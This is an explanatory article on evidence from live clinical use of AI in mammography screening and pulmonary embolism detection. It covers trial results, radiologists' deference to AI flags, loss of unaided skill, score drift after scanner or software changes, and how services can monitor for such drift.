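Once a hospital starts using AI, researchers can study how it affects readers' decisions about real patients, most of them healthy, over a period of years. They have less information about each case, however, because patients with a normal result rarely have further tests.

### What live use can measure

A screening programme can count how many women its readers recall, how many examinations go to arbitration or a consensus meeting, and how many recalled women have cancer. The detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. After two or three years, the programme can also count interval cancers, which are those that appear between screenings.

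Researchers can rarely draw an ROC curve from these counts, because it requires a rating of suspicion and a reliable diagnosis for every case. Screening readers usually record only whether to recall the woman, which gives a single operating point. A missed cancer also looks like a correct negative until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, explain that such a study can compare how many cancers different combinations of readers find, but can't directly estimate their sensitivity.

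The comparison is still useful because randomization makes it likely that the two groups of women have the same prevalence of cancer. If they do, the ratio of their detection rates equals the ratio of the readers' sensitivities. If detection rises while recalls stay level or fall, a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation. But a higher detection rate doesn't always benefit women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding these cancers is called overdiagnosis.

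### Older software in US mammography

Early reader studies suggested that computer-aided detection (CAD) made radiologists more accurate. The FDA cleared the first CAD software for mammography in the late 1990s, insurers soon paid for its use, and it spread widely. Large-scale data from routine practice, however, showed no improvement, and a 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues linked CAD to worse performance, as one of its co-authors recalls in a comment in cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter.

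Pesapane blames the failure partly on the technology and partly on how hospitals evaluated it, introduced it and read alongside it. One likely problem is that readers see far more false marks per cancer in routine screening than in an enriched test set. Newer AI is more accurate, but this history is a good reason to ask for results from clinical practice.

### MASAI: fewer readings, more cancers

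The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden provides the strongest evidence so far because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that the AI, Transpara, scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

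Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes detection rates from Sánchez and the numbers of readings and meetings from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
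| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Examinations sent to a consensus meeting | 3.8% | 3.7% |

The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although news reports said it had cut them by 12%. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial did show that AI was unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

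The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The groups were almost equal in size, and radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The other 65 also raise the measured sensitivity, but they could be cancers that the next screening would have found, cancers that would never have caused harm, or a chance difference between the groups. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

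The gain in sensitivity without a loss of specificity probably came from how radiologists used the AI's scores and marks. A lower threshold alone would have reduced specificity, and additional readings don't explain the gain because no examination had more initial readers than it would have had in the control group. Radiologists may have noticed cancers they would otherwise have overlooked, or become more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall the rest. The trial can't separate these effects because it introduced the scores, the marks and the new division of work together.

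AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) also notes that the trial was limited to one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

### ScreenTrustCAD: AI as an independent reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial that Dembrower and colleagues ran, the AI could not influence anyone's first reading. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each assessed mammograms from 55,581 women without seeing one another's opinions. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's scores and outlines in view, and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found in the same women:

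| First readers | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with AI would have lost 8 cancers that only the radiologist flagged and gained 19 that only the AI flagged. The gain came from having a different second opinion, with the AI set to a sensitive threshold, and a consensus discussion that removed most of the false alarms. Flags rose by 21%, but recalls fell by 4%. The "AI only" row includes the radiologists' consensus decisions, so it doesn't show what would happen if the AI decided alone.

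Murphy reports in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* that the consensus radiologists recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI and 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist had cancer. This difference exaggerates the AI's advantage because the consensus radiologists were stricter about its flags and recalled women only for the most convincing ones. A fairer measure is the number of cancers per 1,000 flags, which was about 10 for the AI and 5 for a single radiologist, so the AI's flags deserved at least as much attention as a colleague's.

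Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the consensus radiologists dismissed AI flags partly because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. If AI replaces one of those colleagues, only one radiologist will have cleared the examination, so recalls could rise, though the trial can't show by how much. Interval cancers also can't be compared between the reader combinations, because every woman had all three readings.

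The hospital has used one radiologist and AI in routine screening since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). Lunit reports that in the first year detection rose by 15% and recalls fell by 11%. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar results from Denmark's screening programme, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A lower threshold alone would be expected to increase false alarms as well as detection, so these results again suggest that something else also changed. But without a group screened in the usual way at the same time, nobody can be sure how much of the change came from AI.

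### PRAIM: an alert after a normal reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a German study of an AI with two thresholds. The software used the lower threshold to tag about 60% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist, and the higher one to select the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". Radiologists first read the safety-net examinations without marks, and if they called one normal, the software showed an alert and outlined the suspicious area. The radiologists could then change their decision or reject the alert.

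The study compared 260,739 women whose examinations at least one radiologist read using the AI software and 201,079 whose examinations both radiologists read without it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the second look could account for most of the additional detection. Each examination had two readers, and the other one might have flagged some of these cancers, so the paper's statement that they would otherwise have been missed may be too strong. The study also cannot show how many cancers were among the alerts that radiologists rejected.

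The normal tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among examinations the AI classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 16 more in the AI group. However, the difference is close to what chance could produce and doesn't account for who read which examinations. Even if it is real, it is small compared with the 204 cancers found after alerts.

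Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert. Normal examinations are easier to read, and the study didn't time the control group, so these figures don't show that the tags made radiologists read faster.

PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that could plausibly have been in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI tagged them normal. Before the correction, recalls were higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and afterwards they were slightly lower. The correction can't account for unrecorded reasons, such as a radiologist switching software because an image looked worrying.

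About 60% of the additional cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Follow-up of interval cancers will help show how much of the extra detection was useful. Two of the paper's authors work for Vara, which makes the AI.

### General radiologists and breast specialists in the United States

Results from Europe may not carry over to the United States, where single reading is the norm and recalls are much more common. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective US study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists using DeepHealth's software. If the AI flagged a mammogram as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast specialist reviewed the examination.

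General radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations, close to the specialists' rate of 4.76 with AI. Recalls rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. The change in the specialists' detection rate was not statistically significant.

A lower threshold probably explains only part of the general radiologists' gain. They recalled about 13.4 more women per 1,000 and found 1.23 more cancers, so cancer was found in about 9% of the additional recalls, compared with 3.4% of recalls before AI. When a reader simply lowers the threshold, cancer is normally found in a smaller share of the additional recalls than of the earlier ones, because the reader has already recalled the most suspicious cases.

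The comparison doesn't show whether the better results came from the AI's help during reading or from the specialist's second look. General radiologists also knew that a specialist might review their negative decisions, which may have changed how readily they recalled women. The study had no data on interval cancers, and its lead author works for DeepHealth. A hospital without specialists to do the review can't assume it would get the same results from the software alone.

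### Pulmonary embolism: disagreement falls

The screening studies mostly report averages over a year or two. In their study of pulmonary embolism, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed radiologists for up to five years after hospitals introduced AI. The study covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites of one US health system, including scans from before the AI was introduced. When the AI detected a clot, it displayed an orange alert with a heatmap and moved the scan up the queue. Radiologists had usually opened the scan before the alert appeared, so the AI mostly served as a check during reading.

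Radiologists' rejection rate for the AI's positive findings fell from 30% to 12% by the second year and then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with only 2% to 3% of its negative findings throughout. Rejection rates for positive findings varied widely between radiologists. In the first year, the 5% with the highest rates rejected at least 65% of these findings. That cut-off fell to 30% by year two and then rose to about 50% by year five, which is inconsistent with a steady increase in deference to the AI.

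Thirty-day mortality was about the same before and after AI, at roughly 5%. This is some evidence against large harms but little evidence about whether diagnosis improved. If AI led to treatment for an additional 0.5% of patients and lowered their risk of death from 30% to 10%, overall mortality would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. With about 42,000 patients in each period, chance could easily produce a difference that large.

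### Learning or growing deference

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open which of the two explains the fall, since both would lower the rejection rate. Suppose the AI raises 1,000 flags a year, of which 850 are right:

| | Year one | Year two, after learning | Year two, with more deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags rejected | 190 | 10 | 76 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 110 | 110 | 44 |
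| All flags rejected | 300 (30%) | 120 (12%) | 120 (12%) |

In the learning scenario, radiologists accept nearly every correct flag and still reject most of the wrong ones, so sensitivity rises without more false positives. When they defer more to the AI, they also find more clots, but they accept 106 wrong flags instead of 40, and some patients take blood thinners they don't need.

The rejection rate may also have fallen because the flags or the readers changed. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so if radiologists had accepted more of the same flags, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should have risen by about 1.9 percentage points. The paper found no clear change in that share, but the share varied from 7% to 14% between months, enough to hide such a rise. Sites also joined at different times and the software's interface changed, so conditions in the second year weren't exactly the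 same as in the first.

Follow-up scans give only limited evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose first flag the radiologist had rejected, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 31% of the second scans and both found none in 65%. Judging from the percentages, this group had only about 26 patients, and a clot on the second scan may have formed after the first.

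The most useful evidence would come from experts independently rereading a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the AI's output or the original report. This would show whether radiologists had become better at telling right flags from wrong ones. The sample should include flags that radiologists accepted, because errors caused by deference would be among them. For a random share of scans, hospitals could also record the radiologist's opinion before showing the AI's output. This would show whether the AI was changing radiologists' minds or they had come to agree with it on their own.

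Data on how radiologists use the alerts are harder to interpret, because a radiologist who ignores an alert may still have examined the scan carefully. Radiologists who hovered over about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of positive findings, while those who hovered over 8% or 45% accepted about 81%.

### Loss of unaided skill

Readers who rely on AI for long enough might become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. If lost skill caused the whole drop, doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

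The study compared two periods without a control group, so Sánchez treats the result as a signal, not proof. The patients may have differed, and doctors may have had less time for each procedure. Once AI is available, the colonoscopies done without it may also no longer be typical. Detection rates vary greatly between settings even without AI. They were 40.4% and 20.3% in two randomized trials that Sánchez describes, so a modest change in the mix of patients could produce a six-point drop.

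In those trials, AI raised adenoma detection to 54.8% and 29.1%. Doctors who lose some unaided skill may therefore still find more adenomas with AI than they did before it was introduced. The loss would matter when the system is unavailable or misses an adenoma, or when doctors move to a hospital without it.

A stronger test would follow doctors with and without access to AI over the same period and regularly measure both groups' unaided performance on comparable patients. Without such a test, we can't tell how quickly skill fades, if it does, or whether practice restores it. The colonoscopy result also can't be applied directly to mammography, where the workflow may make a difference. Readers in ScreenTrustCAD made every first reading without AI, and those in PRAIM made a first decision before any alert, so both groups still practised searching images without AI marks.

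### When the AI's scores shift

An AI's output can also change while its readers stay the same. New scanners produce slightly different images, and software updates can change the score a given image receives. If the AI's threshold stays fixed, the number of flags changes even when the patient mix stays the same.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that, in the UK, Google's AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer. In the equal-variance model, a shift in scores of only 0.3 standard deviations would be enough to produce this difference.

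The researchers then ran the AI at 12 screening sites without letting its output affect care. They had set its thresholds using data from about eight years earlier. In the first two weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the researchers raised the thresholds, its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had aimed to keep its recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's, but at the second service it was still more than 5 points higher.

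The AI's AUC, calculated for each breast, was 0.98 in both the older data and the live data. The AI still ranked cases well, but the threshold no longer suited the scores. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. Resetting the threshold can correct a shift like this, but if the ranking gets worse, the developer may have to retrain the model.

A downward shift is more dangerous than an upward one because staff are likely to notice extra flags but may mistake a drop in flags for an improvement. In the same model, a downward shift of 0.3 standard deviations would cut the AI's recall rate from 6.3% to 3.4% and its sensitivity, counting all cancers that appeared within 39 months, from 54% to 42%. Staff would see fewer false alarms immediately, but most of the missed cancers would appear only months or years later.

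### Monitoring that would catch a shift

The share of examinations the AI flags provides the quickest warning. At a service that screens 500 women a week, a rise from 6.3% to 10.9% means about 55 flags a week instead of 32. Chance would usually shift the weekly count by no more than about 11 either way, so the rise would be noticeable quickly. A change in cancer detection takes far longer to notice. If detection fell from 6.0 to 5.4 per 1,000 women, the same service would need about 67,000 examinations, or two and a half years, before the shortfall reached twice its standard error.

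Flag rates can change even when the AI is not at fault, for example when more women attend for the first time. The UK researchers saw large swings from week to week in both AI and human results. Services should therefore track flags separately for each scanner and software version, and compare them with the human recall rate for the same women. If the flag rate rises on one scanner while human recalls stay level, that suggests the AI is the cause.

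Some checks can come before a change reaches patients. Running stored images through updated software shows whether their scores change. Stored images come from old scanners, so they can't test a new one, and the AI should first run silently on the new scanner's images. The first threshold also needs checking in use. In ScreenTrustCAD, the researchers chose a threshold to raise detection by 2%, but the paper's discussion reports an actual rise of 6% and recommends repeated calibration. In PRAIM, the manufacturer updated the AI models three times during the study and monitored their output live.

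Pesapane recommends that radiologists write one line each time they overrule the AI or change a decision because of it. A sudden run of rejected flags from one scanner could reveal a problem, but only if readers still examine flags critically. Those whose trust in the AI has grown over several years may accept new errors along with the correct flags. Readers should know when the software, scanner or threshold has changed, because their experience of the old flags may no longer apply.
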